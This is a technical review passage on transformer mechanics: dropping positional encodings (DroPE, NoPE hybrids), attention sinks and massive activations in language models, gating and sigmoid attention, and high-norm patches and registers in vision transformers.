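Removing the positional encoding is appealing for long texts, if a language model can do without it. RoPE's slow pairs turn so little per token that they never complete a circle in training, so a longer text produces angles that did not occur in training. Engineers usually slow the rotations to avoid this. Gelberg and colleagues show that slowing them mostly alters the slow pairs, which heads use to match content, and hardly affects the fast pairs in previous-token heads. A model with YaRN, a popular version of this rescaling, still predicted ordinary text well at twice its training length, but it could not retrieve facts from far back. It performed much like a model that received only the most recent part of the text.

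Training without an encoding from the start is slow, however. Token embeddings begin small and similar, which makes attention nearly even, and even averaging keeps the vectors similar in the next layer. Gelberg and colleagues measured how strongly the first training updates push a head toward attending to the current or the previous token. The push was much weaker in NoPE models than in RoPE models, and the difference grew with depth. (Allen-Zhu's explanation of Canon layers is similar: a convolution connects neighbours before attention has learned to.)

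Their method, DroPE, is therefore to train a model with RoPE, remove the encoding from every layer and continue training briefly at the original text length. In the cleanest comparison, they trained half-billion-parameter models on 16 billion tokens. The DroPE model had RoPE for the first 14 billion and no encoding for the last 2 billion. Its final perplexity was the same as that of the model that kept RoPE throughout, and better than that of the model that never had it.

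They then hid facts in texts twice as long as those in training and counted how often each model retrieved them. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| Model | Several facts requested | One fact among many | All values under one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE, NTK rescaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| NoPE from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

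DroPE was best on all three tasks, although it still failed more often than it succeeded.

The method also works on finished models. SmolLM, an open model with 360 million parameters, had trained on 600 billion tokens. After DroPE, it recovered over 95% of its original benchmark performance within 5 billion further tokens, or 0.8% of its original training. On five long-text tests, some with inputs more than 80 times its training length of 2,048 tokens, it averaged 30.5, compared with 19.9 for YaRN. This comparison somewhat favours DroPE, because the DroPE model was trained on at least 30 billion additional tokens and also normalised its queries and keys. Two larger models, trained on 20 billion further tokens, showed smaller gains over the best rescaling method. SmolLM-1.7B scored 21.5 with DroPE and 18.5 with rescaling, and Llama2-7B scored 26.1 and 21.9.

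NoPE models also have a length limit. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) finds that the heads in such a model start to spread their attention over more tokens at about the text length where its predictions get worse. This is the dilution described earlier for induction heads.

### Relative position from local layers

Some recent large models use NoPE in their global attention layers, which can access the entire text. They alternate these with layers that need less computation and mix information mainly between nearby tokens. In Kimi K3, a large open model of this kind from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, these other layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which replaces attention over stored tokens with a fixed-size memory that decays and updates at every step. Other models of this kind use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends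 only to the last $w$ tokens.

Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain how the global layers can still distinguish near from far. The output of a sliding-window head at position $i$ is

$$y_i=\sum_{d=0}^{w-1}\alpha_i(d)\,W_{OV}\,x_{i-d}$$

where $\alpha_i(d)$ is the attention weight on the token $d$ steps back. They compare this to a convolution whose weights depend on the data. The window has a fixed set of offsets, like a kernel, but the text determines how much each offset counts, and all of them share the matrix $W_{OV}$.

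Suppose the head attends evenly and the vectors it reads are unrelated. With a window of 64, the outputs at neighbouring positions are averages of 64 vectors each, of which they share 63. At a distance of $d$ they share $w-d$, so their cosine similarity is

$$c(d)=\frac{w-d}{w}=1-\frac dw$$

up to the width of the window, and zero beyond it. This is the effect that Zuo and colleagues described, except that a window never dilutes it. A global head that averages over everything has 1,000 vectors in its output at position 1,000, and position 990 shares 99% of them. The next table compares the two, using the formula $\sqrt{j/i}$ for global averaging.

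| Distance between positions | 1 | 10 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 128, anywhere in the text | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Global averaging, position 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Global averaging, position 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A later global layer can turn this similarity into a preference for recent tokens. Its score, $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, is higher for nearby tokens if $W_{QK}$ responds to the features that neighbours share. The preference is gradual, since with a window of 128 each additional token of distance lowers the similarity by less than 0.01. It can direct a head to the last few dozen tokens but is poorly suited to picking out exactly the previous one. Local layers with RoPE can do that themselves.

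Dawes and colleagues tested the account on models with 120 million and 350 million parameters, trained on 12 and 24 billion tokens. The models alternated sliding-window and global NoPE layers, with windows ranging from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On textbook passages of 8,192 tokens, they measured the similarity between vectors at every distance up to 4,096, along with the scores in the global layers.

Before training, the outputs of a layer with a window of 128 became less similar with distance in the same way throughout the text. In a global layer, outputs at later positions were so alike that most distances were indistinguishable. Training and depth both strengthened the pattern in the hybrids. Attention scores in the global layers hardly depended on distance at first, but came to favour recent tokens early in training. The pattern also appeared on random tokens, though less consistently in the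 scores, which suggests that it does not arise only because neighbouring words in a textbook tend to concern the same subject.

Smaller windows gave stronger similarity between neighbours and lower loss. In models without RoPE in the local layers, large windows made training collapse, as expected if the global layers depend on a signal that large windows make too weak. But in models with RoPE in the local layers, the global scores favoured recent tokens to about the same degree at every window size, so this preference can't easily explain why smaller windows did better in these models. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully isolate the signal's causal role.

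The same reasoning applies to KDA. If the memory keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its contents at each step, the similarity between outputs $d$ steps apart is about $\lambda^d$, which again does not depend on the length of the text. At both sizes, models with KDA layers developed the same two patterns, in the vectors and in the scores.

These hybrids seem to represent the distances between tokens but not their absolute positions. Dawes and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puvvada and others, in which probes could predict absolute position from models that used global NoPE attention in every layer but not from hybrids. A full local window always contains the same number of tokens, so its output doesn't indicate how many tokens came before. The global layers could still compute something like $1/t$, and it is unclear why they don't. Perhaps it adds little once the local layers provide distance.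 In this respect a hybrid is closer to a convolution without padding than to an ordinary NoPE transformer.

Hybrids of this kind also work better on long texts. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained models with 376 million to 1 billion parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens. Removing RoPE from the global layers improved results within and beyond that length, whether the local layers used sliding windows or a fading memory. For the longer texts, they also scaled up the attention scores in the NoPE layers with the logarithm of the text length to keep attention from spreading out. In most of their comparisons, however, a mixture of three RoPE heads to one NoPE head did best.

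Sliding-window hybrids were better at lengths they had never trained on, but the fading-memory hybrids overtook them after further training on texts of 32,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues then restricted the fading memory to a window as well. The resulting model found a single hidden fact every time in texts of 64,000 tokens, 16 times its training length.

*Chimera* (2026), an image generation model, also drops the causal mask from its global attention layers, so they read in both directions. It has three KDA layers for every global attention layer and uses no positional encoding in either. Without a mask or positional encodings, global attention alone would treat the image as an unordered set of patches, the condition under which the missing-word model of Haviv and colleagues failed. The order must therefore come from the KDA layers, which process the patches one after another.

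## The first token, attention sinks and massive activations

In most language models, many attention heads give the largest share of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The same token usually has a few enormous values in its residual stream, called massive activations. Both effects result from the causal mask, which also gives models without positional encodings information about position.

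Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured sinks by averaging the attention that the first token receives from all $T$ tokens of a text:

$$\alpha^h=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}A^h_{i1}$$

They counted head $h$ as a sink head if this average was above 0.3. The sink ratio is the percentage of such heads in the model. On texts of 64 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would have an average of about 0.07. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of the heads passed on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens, so attention sinks depend little on the meaning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, raised the threshold to 0.8, and 78% of the heads in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 still passed.

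Massive activations are typically several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained for *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the largest was 3,818. They occur in only a few channels and on only a few tokens, mainly the first one and sometimes full stops or line breaks. (Some image patches in vision transformers have similar outliers.)

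### A position that can read only itself

The mask leaves the token at position 1 with nothing to read but itself. The softmax of a single score is always 1, so every head has $A^h_{11}=1$, and the output of an attention layer becomes

$$y_1=\sum_h W^h_{OV}\,x_1=\Big(\sum_h W^h_{OV}\Big)x_1$$

The matrix in brackets is the same for every text, so at position 1 the whole attention layer reduces to one fixed linear map. At later positions, the output is a mixture that depends on the other tokens.

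A fixed map can mark the first token only if it doesn't treat later tokens the same way. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Llama 2 does this. In the model's first attention layer, a token's query is nearly orthogonal to its own key, so later tokens attend mostly to the tokens before them, while the first token can attend only to itself. After this layer, the input weights of a single MLP neuron were enough to separate first tokens from all others.

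Models with sliding-window attention provide a check on this explanation. Late in a text, the first token lies outside the window. Gu and colleagues found that the earliest token still inside the window typically doesn't become the sink in its place. That token had predecessors of its own to attend to, so it never acquired the distinctive representation that marks the first token.

Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations at the first position depend on which token is there. In seven Llama and Qwen models, they placed each token in the vocabulary first. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens produced massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Most of the tokens that didn't produce them at the first position were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values, probably because they seldom occurred in training.

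Full stops and line breaks can also reach the same state. In the early layers, they attend mostly to themselves even though they could attend to other tokens, so several heads apply nearly the same map to them as to a first token.

### How the mark becomes a sink

The next step takes place in an early MLP. In Llama 2 7B, it is the MLP of the second of 32 layers. These models use an MLP that multiplies two projections of its input together:

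$$\text{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For first tokens, Sun and colleagues found that it changes its inputs very little, so each output channel is approximately a sum of products of two linear functions of $x$. In the few channels with massive activations, one term dominates this sum:

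$$\text{MLP}(x)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2$$

The unit vector $s$ is nearly the same for all of these channels, and $\lambda_k$ is very large. The preceding attention layers turn the first token's vector toward $s$, and the MLP then amplifies it. The square makes the MLP highly selective. Its input has 4,096 entries and a standard length of $\sqrt{4096}=64$, so a vector along $s$ gives $4096\,\lambda_k$, while a vector in a random direction gives about $\lambda_k$ on average. Because the channels share nearly the same $s$, they become large together and in nearly constant proportions.

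The large values then stay in the residual stream because the amounts that later layers add to these channels are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or a few layers cancel the large values by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

Each layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. The usual normalisation divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its number of channels:

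$$\tilde x=\sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

Suppose a token has values of 2,000 and 1,000 in two channels and values of 1 or −1 in the other 4,094. Its vector has a length of about 2,237, so normalisation multiplies every entry by 0.029. The two large values become 57 and 29, and the others become 0.029 or −0.029. Two tokens with the same large values but unrelated entries elsewhere then have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Without the large values, it would be close to zero. Normalisation therefore removes nearly all of the difference between the two tokens. Sun and colleagues measured the same effect in Llama 2 7B, where the similarity between tokens with massive activations varied before the amplifying MLP but was close to 1 after it.

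A nearly constant input gives a nearly constant key that a head can learn to match. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the first token gets a high score in almost any text. In other heads, the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys. Gu and colleagues found that the key's direction matters more than its length. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's keys are shorter than average but point in nearly the same direction as the queries. The first token's value vectors are also short, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream.

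Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, changed the constant vector directly by letting the first token read the whole prompt at a single layer, while keeping the mask for all other tokens. The first token's vector, normally almost identical for every input, then varied with the prompt. In Qwen3-VL, it could be used to identify the right prompt among 500 up to 97% of the time. Attention to the first token fell by 52 percentage points in that model, as expected if the heads depend on a constant key, but by only 2 points in Llama 3.1 8B. One possible reason for the small drop in Llama is that if massive activations are already present at the chosen layer, normalisation will shrink any information the first token picks up.

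### Removing one effect without the other

To test whether the two effects must arise together, Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. They calculated the sink ratio with the same threshold of 0.3 and 64-token texts, but counted a sink at any position in the first half of the text.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
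|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Block outputs, queries and keys normalised | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Squashing function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Head dimension of 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Gate on each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The model in the second row normalises the output of each attention layer and MLP, which prevents very large values from entering the residual stream. On the input side, it normalises only the queries and keys. Its massive activations almost disappear, but most of its sinks remain. The model in the third row uses a squashing function that limits each number separately, so one huge value cannot shrink the others as it can under normalisation. Its heads still attend to the first token. Massive activations are therefore one way to make a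 sink, and models can learn another when massive activations are unavailable.

Attention sinks can also form without the amplifying MLP. When Sun and colleagues replaced every MLP with a single linear layer or with more attention, the sink ratio rose to 59% and 74% respectively. The peak activation fell below 700 because the large values had to build up gradually over many layers. Turning off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the peak to 12,275 but lowered the sink ratio to 33.8%. Once a few channels dominate the vector, making them larger hardly changes its normalised form, so a higher peak need not produce more sinks.

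Among the architectural settings without a gate, head dimension affected the sinks most. Sun and colleagues explain that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from ordinary keys, and eight are apparently too few. Reducing the dimension from 128 to 8 also shrinks the attention layer, which may contribute to the worse perplexity. But the sink ratio was still only 11.0% in a model with 512 heads of dimension 8, the same total size as the baseline. With 16 heads of dimension 256, it was 52.1%.

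### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 has two features that Llama lacks. It adds a learned vector to the embedding at each position, and its heads add a constant vector $b$, called a bias, to every query. Leaving out the bias on the keys, the score before scaling is

$$s_{ij}=(W_Qx_i+b)\cdot(W_Kx_j)=(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)+b\cdot(W_Kx_j)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the reading position $i$. If it is large for some token $j$, every later token attends more to $j$, regardless of its own content.

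In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the query bias contributes an unusually large amount to the first position's attention score. The first layer's MLP turns the first position's vector into one with massive activations in three channels. In most layers, the key matrices map these channels to the direction of the query bias, which gives the first position a high score.

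They tested the circuit on 300 texts (reviews, mathematics problems and code), each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11 of the 12-layer model.

| Change to the model | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Second position's vector placed at the first position | 0.017 |
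| First token's content set to zero | 0.561 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 |
| Three massive-activation channels removed from the keys | 0.367 |
| Three random channels removed from the keys | 0.563 |

The sink depends on the first token's position vector, which is essential, and almost not at all on the token's content. Exchanging the signals that the first MLP produced for positions 1 and 2 reduced attention on the first token to 0.035. Similarly exchanging the raw position vectors at the same point in the network left it at 0.557, so the later layers depend on the processed signal. Removing the biases, the MLPs or the three channels still left a considerable sink, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute.

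Each part of this circuit is missing from at least one other model that has sinks. Many models have no query biases, for example, and Sun and colleagues' attention-only model has no MLPs. Gu and colleagues trained small models with six ways of handling position, including NoPE, and all of them developed sinks, with sink ratios between 18% and 36%. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures must form sinks through different circuits.

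This is convincing at the level of individual weights, since a model cannot use a bias it doesn't have, although Ran-Milo and colleagues note that it could imitate one with a feature that is always active. At a coarser level, GPT-2 and Llama share a mechanism in which an early MLP turns a sign of the first position into a few very large values, which the heads then match. Some of Sun and colleagues' models don't share it, because they have sinks with hardly any massive activations. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore expect a repair designed for one architecture to fail on others, and training to rebuild the sink if designers remove only one of its parts.

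### Repeated words that resemble a first token

GPT-2 and Llama also respond differently to a text made up of one repeated token. Gu and colleagues gave several models 64 copies of the same token. The sink ratio for the first position fell to zero in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, but in GPT2-XL it fell only to 62%, from 77% on ordinary text.

In the Llama and Mistral models, position affects only the attention scores, so a sequence of 64 copies of one token has the same output at every position, as it would in a NoPE model. All 64 copies develop massive activations and share the attention. GPT-2 adds a different position vector to each copy, so the first remains distinct.

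Ordinary text before the repetitions does not prevent this for long. Suppose five other tokens come before 1,000 copies of "the", and a head gives every token the same score. The last copy gives the five other tokens $5/1005$ of its attention, or about 0.5%. Nearly all the rest goes to copies of "the", so the head's output for the last copy is almost the same as if that copy had attended only to itself. Yona and colleagues proved that as the repetitions continue, the last copy's representation converges to that of a single "the" with nothing before it. This holds even when the scores are unequal, because their range is limited and enough copies will outweigh the prefix.

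The early layers thus detect a token whose attention output reflects only its own content, which reliably marks the first position in ordinary text. After a long repetition, many positions show the same sign, and the amplifying neurons respond to all of them. In four Llama and Mistral models, this happened after several hundred to a few thousand copies. The extra sinks disturb attention in later layers, and the model may stop repeating the word and produce unrelated text.

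Yona and colleagues set a few of the amplifying neurons to zero to check that the true first token and the repeated ones share a mechanism. This greatly shortened the vectors in both cases. However, some tokens in Llama 2, such as "Another" and "dust", did not become sinks no matter how many times they repeated. The layer in which the heads avoid a token's own key was also specific to Llama 2, so other models must detect the first token somewhat differently.

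### A place for unneeded attention

One explanation for why models learn sinks is that the softmax makes the weights in each row of the attention pattern add up to one. A head therefore has to put weight on some token, even when the text contains nothing relevant to it.

For example, consider an induction head that gives a score of 15 to a token whose predecessor matches the current token and a score of 0 to every other token. If a text of 1,000 tokens contains no match, the head copies the average of all 1,000 tokens, which is useless and may interfere with other predictions. Now suppose the first token always has a score of 10. It then receives

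$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+999}\approx 96\%$$

of the attention when there is no match. Because its value vector is short, the head adds almost nothing. If a match does occur, it takes about 99% of the attention away from the sink. The sink's score acts as a threshold that a match has to exceed before the head does anything. Induction heads do attend to the first token when they find no match. So does the head in Gemma 7B that otherwise looks for an apostrophe, and Barbero and colleagues found that the start token has the smallest value vector in that head while the apostrophe has the largest.

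Unlike attention weights, a kernel's weights don't have to add up to one, and positive and negative contributions can cancel, so a curve detector can have an activation of zero where there is no curve.

Gu and colleagues tested the explanation in small models by adding an alternative target for attention, a learned key in each head with its value fixed at zero. The sink moved to this key in 73% of the heads and disappeared from the first token, while the loss stayed about the same. When they gave the extra key a large fixed value instead, attention returned to the first token, so a sink apparently needs a value near zero.

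They also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without requiring the weights to add up to one. Only 0.4% of the heads then had a sink, and the loss was slightly lower. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to add up to one, the share of heads with a sink rose to 30%. In a billion-parameter model, removing the constraint reduced this share from 45% to 2.5%, with a slightly higher loss (3.10 instead of 3.07). This is the best evidence that sinks in these models come from the normalisation in the softmax.

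The first token works well as an attention sink because every later token can attend to it and the model can easily identify it, but sinks can also form at other positions. When Gu and colleagues put random tokens at the first two positions of every training text, the sink moved mostly to the second position. When they always put the same token at the second or third position, the sink moved there.

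### Gates instead of sinks

If heads use the first token to switch themselves off, an explicit switch should make sinks unnecessary. Gated attention provides one by multiplying each head's output by a number that the model computes from the current token's vector:

$$y_i=\sum_h g^h(x_i)\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,W^h_{OV}\,x_j$$

A gate $g^h(x_i)$ close to zero makes the output of head $h$ at position $i$ close to zero, whatever its attention pattern. Sun and colleagues found a sink ratio of 6.4% and a peak activation of 186 with a separate gate for each head, and 4.5% and 202 with a separate gate for each channel of each head. Both models predicted text as well as the baseline.

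Other gates were much less effective. A gate whose value was fixed after training left the sink ratio at 41–44%, and one that depended only on the token's position left it at 41%. When the gate depended on the token's original embedding, or when all the heads shared one gate, the ratio was 31%. The sink therefore seems to provide a switch that depends on the context and can differ between heads. The static gates also show that adding parameters or another multiplication is not enough by itself.

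Gated attention is useful because massive activations make it hard to store a model's activations in fewer bits. If 8-bit numbers have to cover the range from −3,818 to 3,818 in equal steps, each step is about 30 wide, and most ordinary values round to zero. With a peak of 202, the steps are about 1.6 wide. The normalisation change in the table has an even lower peak but leaves the sinks in place, so it is an option when compact storage is the only aim.

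These models had gates from the start of training, and a model with gates or sigmoid attention can learn to do without a sink. Removing the sink from a trained model that has come to depend on it can do serious damage. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a start token always in the first position. When they left that token out after training, the sink ratio fell from 91% to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

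### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose, more broadly, that sinks help keep the vectors at different positions distinct. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and with many layers or a long text, this mixing can make the vectors too similar to be useful. A head that attends to the first token mixes very little, which would limit this effect.

They express this as a bound on how much a small change to token $i$ can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers. In simplified form,

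$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\|\ \leq\ C^L\sum_{\text{paths}}\bar\alpha^{(L)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

The sum runs over all routes from $i$ to $j$ through the layers. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention along one step of the route, added up over the heads, with an extra term for a token's own residual stream. If a head spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, each gets 0.1. If 80% goes to a sink instead and the ten tokens share the rest equally, each gets 0.02. Along a route through two such heads, the product falls from 0.01 to 0.0004.

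To test this in Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the network. The change affected the other tokens much more when the start token was removed. The attention patterns also became smoother without it, as the explanation predicts. But Gemma had learned to rely on that token, so removing it could have disrupted the model in other ways.

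The explanation also predicts more sinks in larger models, which have more mixing to control. In the Llama 3.1 family, the percentage of heads above the 0.8 threshold rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model (32 layers) to 73% at 70 billion (80 layers) and 78% at 405 billion (126 layers). This fits the prediction, but the models differ in more than depth. The larger ones might instead have more sinks because they have more specialised heads that are inactive on most text.

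The evidence on text length is less consistent. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, using 5 billion tokens for each model. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. In the much larger models of Sun and colleagues, the sink ratio was 42% with a maximum length of 256 tokens and 46% with 1,024 or 4,096. Sinks may increase with text length only when texts are very short or models have had little training.

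The last row of the earlier table conflicts more seriously with the idea that sinks mainly protect against mixing in long texts. Sun and colleagues left the first 1,023 positions out of the training loss, so the model only had to make predictions for tokens with a long text before them. Under that idea, sinks should have been at least as common, but the sink ratio fell from 46% to 13%, while the peak activation increased tenfold. When the loss started at position 2,048, the ratio was 1.2% or 5.8%, depending on the maximum length. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads predict from nearby words by letting them ignore distant text when it isn't useful.

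That conclusion may be too strong, because they measured the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens. These models were never trained to predict tokens so early in a text, and their heads might behave differently at position 3,000. Measuring sinks at the positions where the models were trained to predict tokens would be a fairer test of both explanations.

The gating results fit both explanations, because a closed gate lets a head stay inactive when it has nothing relevant to read and also reduces mixing. The explanations agree that a head attending to the sink does almost nothing, but differ on why that is useful. Experiments provide good evidence that heads need a way to do nothing, but the evidence that they need it to keep vectors distinct is more indirect.

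Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a model can work well even when the sink contains information. With the same step-by-step prompts, letting the first token attend to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on four text benchmarks from 56.2 to 60.9. They chose the layer for each benchmark using a tenth of its questions and tested on the rest. In Qwen3-VL, attention moved away from the first token once that token contained information, much as it did in Gu and colleagues' models when the extra key had a large value.

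### By-product or necessity

Sun and colleagues describe the combination of attention sinks and massive activations as a by-product of standard transformer design. The evidence is strong for massive activations, because their size depends heavily on how the model normalises its vectors, and models without them predict text just as well.

Sinks are less likely to be an accident. They appeared with every type of MLP, normalisation and positional encoding in these experiments, and became more common with more training. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training text to 200 billion tokens, the sink ratio rose from 46% to 63%, while the peak activation fell by half. Ran-Milo and colleagues take the variety of circuits as a sign that sinks meet a real computational need. The design itself may create that need, since sigmoid attention and suitable gates remove most sinks. In a standard softmax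 transformer, sinks are probably useful because the architecture has no other simple way to switch off a head.

A result from outside transformers complicates this explanation. Mamba has no softmax, but Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, found a similar concentration on the first token in Falcon-Mamba-7B. Although Mamba updates a memory instead of attending to stored tokens, its output at position $i$ can still be written as a weighted sum of the inputs up to that point. In one channel, with $\Delta$ a positive step size that the model computes from each token, the weight on token $j$ is

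$$A_{ij}=(x_i^\top S\,x_j)\,\Delta(x_j)\,\exp\Big(-a\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\Delta(x_k)\Big)$$

These weights can be negative and need not add up to one. The exponential factor also shrinks with distance, which should put the first token at a disadvantage. But when Nguyen and colleagues applied a version of the sink measure to 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer, the first token had the highest score, and its score grew with depth.

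The constraint that attention weights add up to one therefore can't be the only cause of concentration on the first token. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the effect to the order of computation. No other token influences the first, but the first influences every later token, both directly and through the tokens in between. They prove that in a simplified model with continuous depth, the later tokens converge to the first token's direction or its opposite from nearly all starting points. Wu and colleagues described a similar accumulation of influence in masked attention.

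This may be a different phenomenon from the sinks in transformers. In a transformer, attending to the first token adds little to the attending token's vector. In the theory for Mamba, the first token pulls the others toward itself, which is closer to the over-mixing that Barbero and colleagues think sinks prevent. The weights alone cannot show which of these happens in Falcon-Mamba, because a large weight may multiply a small or a large contribution. The evidence on Mamba is also mixed, since Ran-Milo and colleagues cite a 2025 study of it among reports of architectures with little or no sink. Removing the first token's contribution in the last layers of Falcon-Mamba and measuring how much the later tokens' vectors change would help distinguish the two cases.

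## High-norm patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer takes the same kind of input as a convolutional network but moves information between locations by attention. It cuts an image into square patches and uses each patch as a token, so a 224×224-pixel image with 14×14-pixel patches gives a 16×16 grid of 256 tokens. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector, and most models add a learned vector for its position. Many also have a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and whose final vector summarises the whole image.

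Vision transformers have no causal mask, so no patch has to attend only to itself, as the first token of a text does in a causal language model. Attention sinks still form, and according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), they tend to fall on background patches.

### Patches that lose their own content

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) described high-norm patches in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled photographs. In the largest version of DINOv2, the final vectors of most patches had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm patches closely resembled their neighbours when they entered the network, and most were part of a uniform background. Their norms separated from the rest around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six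 model sizes.

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single patches to find out what the vectors contained. Some probes predicted the patch's position or its pixels, and others classified the whole image.

| Probe | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, correct | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Position, average error in patches | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Pixels, reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
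| Type of aircraft, correct | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car, correct | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet class, correct | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

A high-norm patch of empty sky therefore contains far more information about the type of aircraft than an ordinary patch does, but less about its own position and content. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

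High-norm patches differ from ordinary patches in degree. They still keep some information about their position. Ordinary patches can be used to classify ImageNet images fairly well, so attention gives every patch some information about the rest of the image.

High-norm patches are also more common near the border. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to people usually putting the object in the middle of a photograph, which leaves the background at the edges. In a convolutional network, by contrast, zero padding makes the border special.

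### Registers

Darcet and colleagues then gave the model extra tokens, called registers, to use for this purpose. Registers have learned starting vectors, and the model processes them along with the patches and discards them at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps, but they generally used four, which added less than 2% to the computation.

The registers took over the role of the high-norm patches. In one test, the aircraft type could be identified correctly from a register 71.1% of the time, compared with 73.3% from a high-norm patch in a model without registers. With registers, DINOv2's score for labelling every pixel rose from 46.6 to 47.9, and its score for locating objects by comparing patch vectors rose from 35.3 to 55.4. The object-location score of OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, fell slightly from 38.8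 to 37.1, although its high-norm patches had disappeared too.

It is less clear what other tokens get from a register or a high-norm patch. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sink in the largest DINOv2 model. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so a head attending to them did almost nothing, as in language models. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every patch. Setting these value vectors to zero changed the final patch vectors substantially. Replacing them with those from another image's sink had a much smaller effect, so most of what these sinks send to the patches doesn't depend on the image.

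That fits poorly with the idea of a store of information about the particular image, but registers do contain such information. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct photographs from a frozen model's output. Giving the decoder four registers as well as all the patches reduced a standard measure of error by 9.5% for DINOv2 and 5.2% for its successor, DINOv3.

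*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) explains why this information is easy to miss. In the largest DINOv2, the register with the highest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, because a few channels with huge values dominated the comparison. The model's layer normalisation shrinks those values before the vector enters attention, making the smaller, image-dependent ones easier to use.

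They also found that the class token in large models attends mainly to registers. When they restricted its attention in the last layer to patches, its output hardly changed in small models but had little in common with the normal output in the largest model. The class token may therefore get image-specific information from the registers while the patches receive a nearly constant vector, which would reconcile the two sets of results. This also means a clean attention map over the patches may not show which parts of the photograph determined the model's answer.

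### The neurons that create them

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the large norms in a version of OpenCLIP to the MLP in layer 6. Fewer than ten of its neurons were consistently very active on high-norm patches. (A few MLP neurons play a similar part for the first token in Llama 2.)

Changing the activations of these "register neurons" controlled where the high-norm patches appeared. When each neuron's highest activation was copied to a chosen position and the neuron was set to zero everywhere else, the large norm and the attention moved to that position. The high-norm patches could even be arranged in the shape of a heart.

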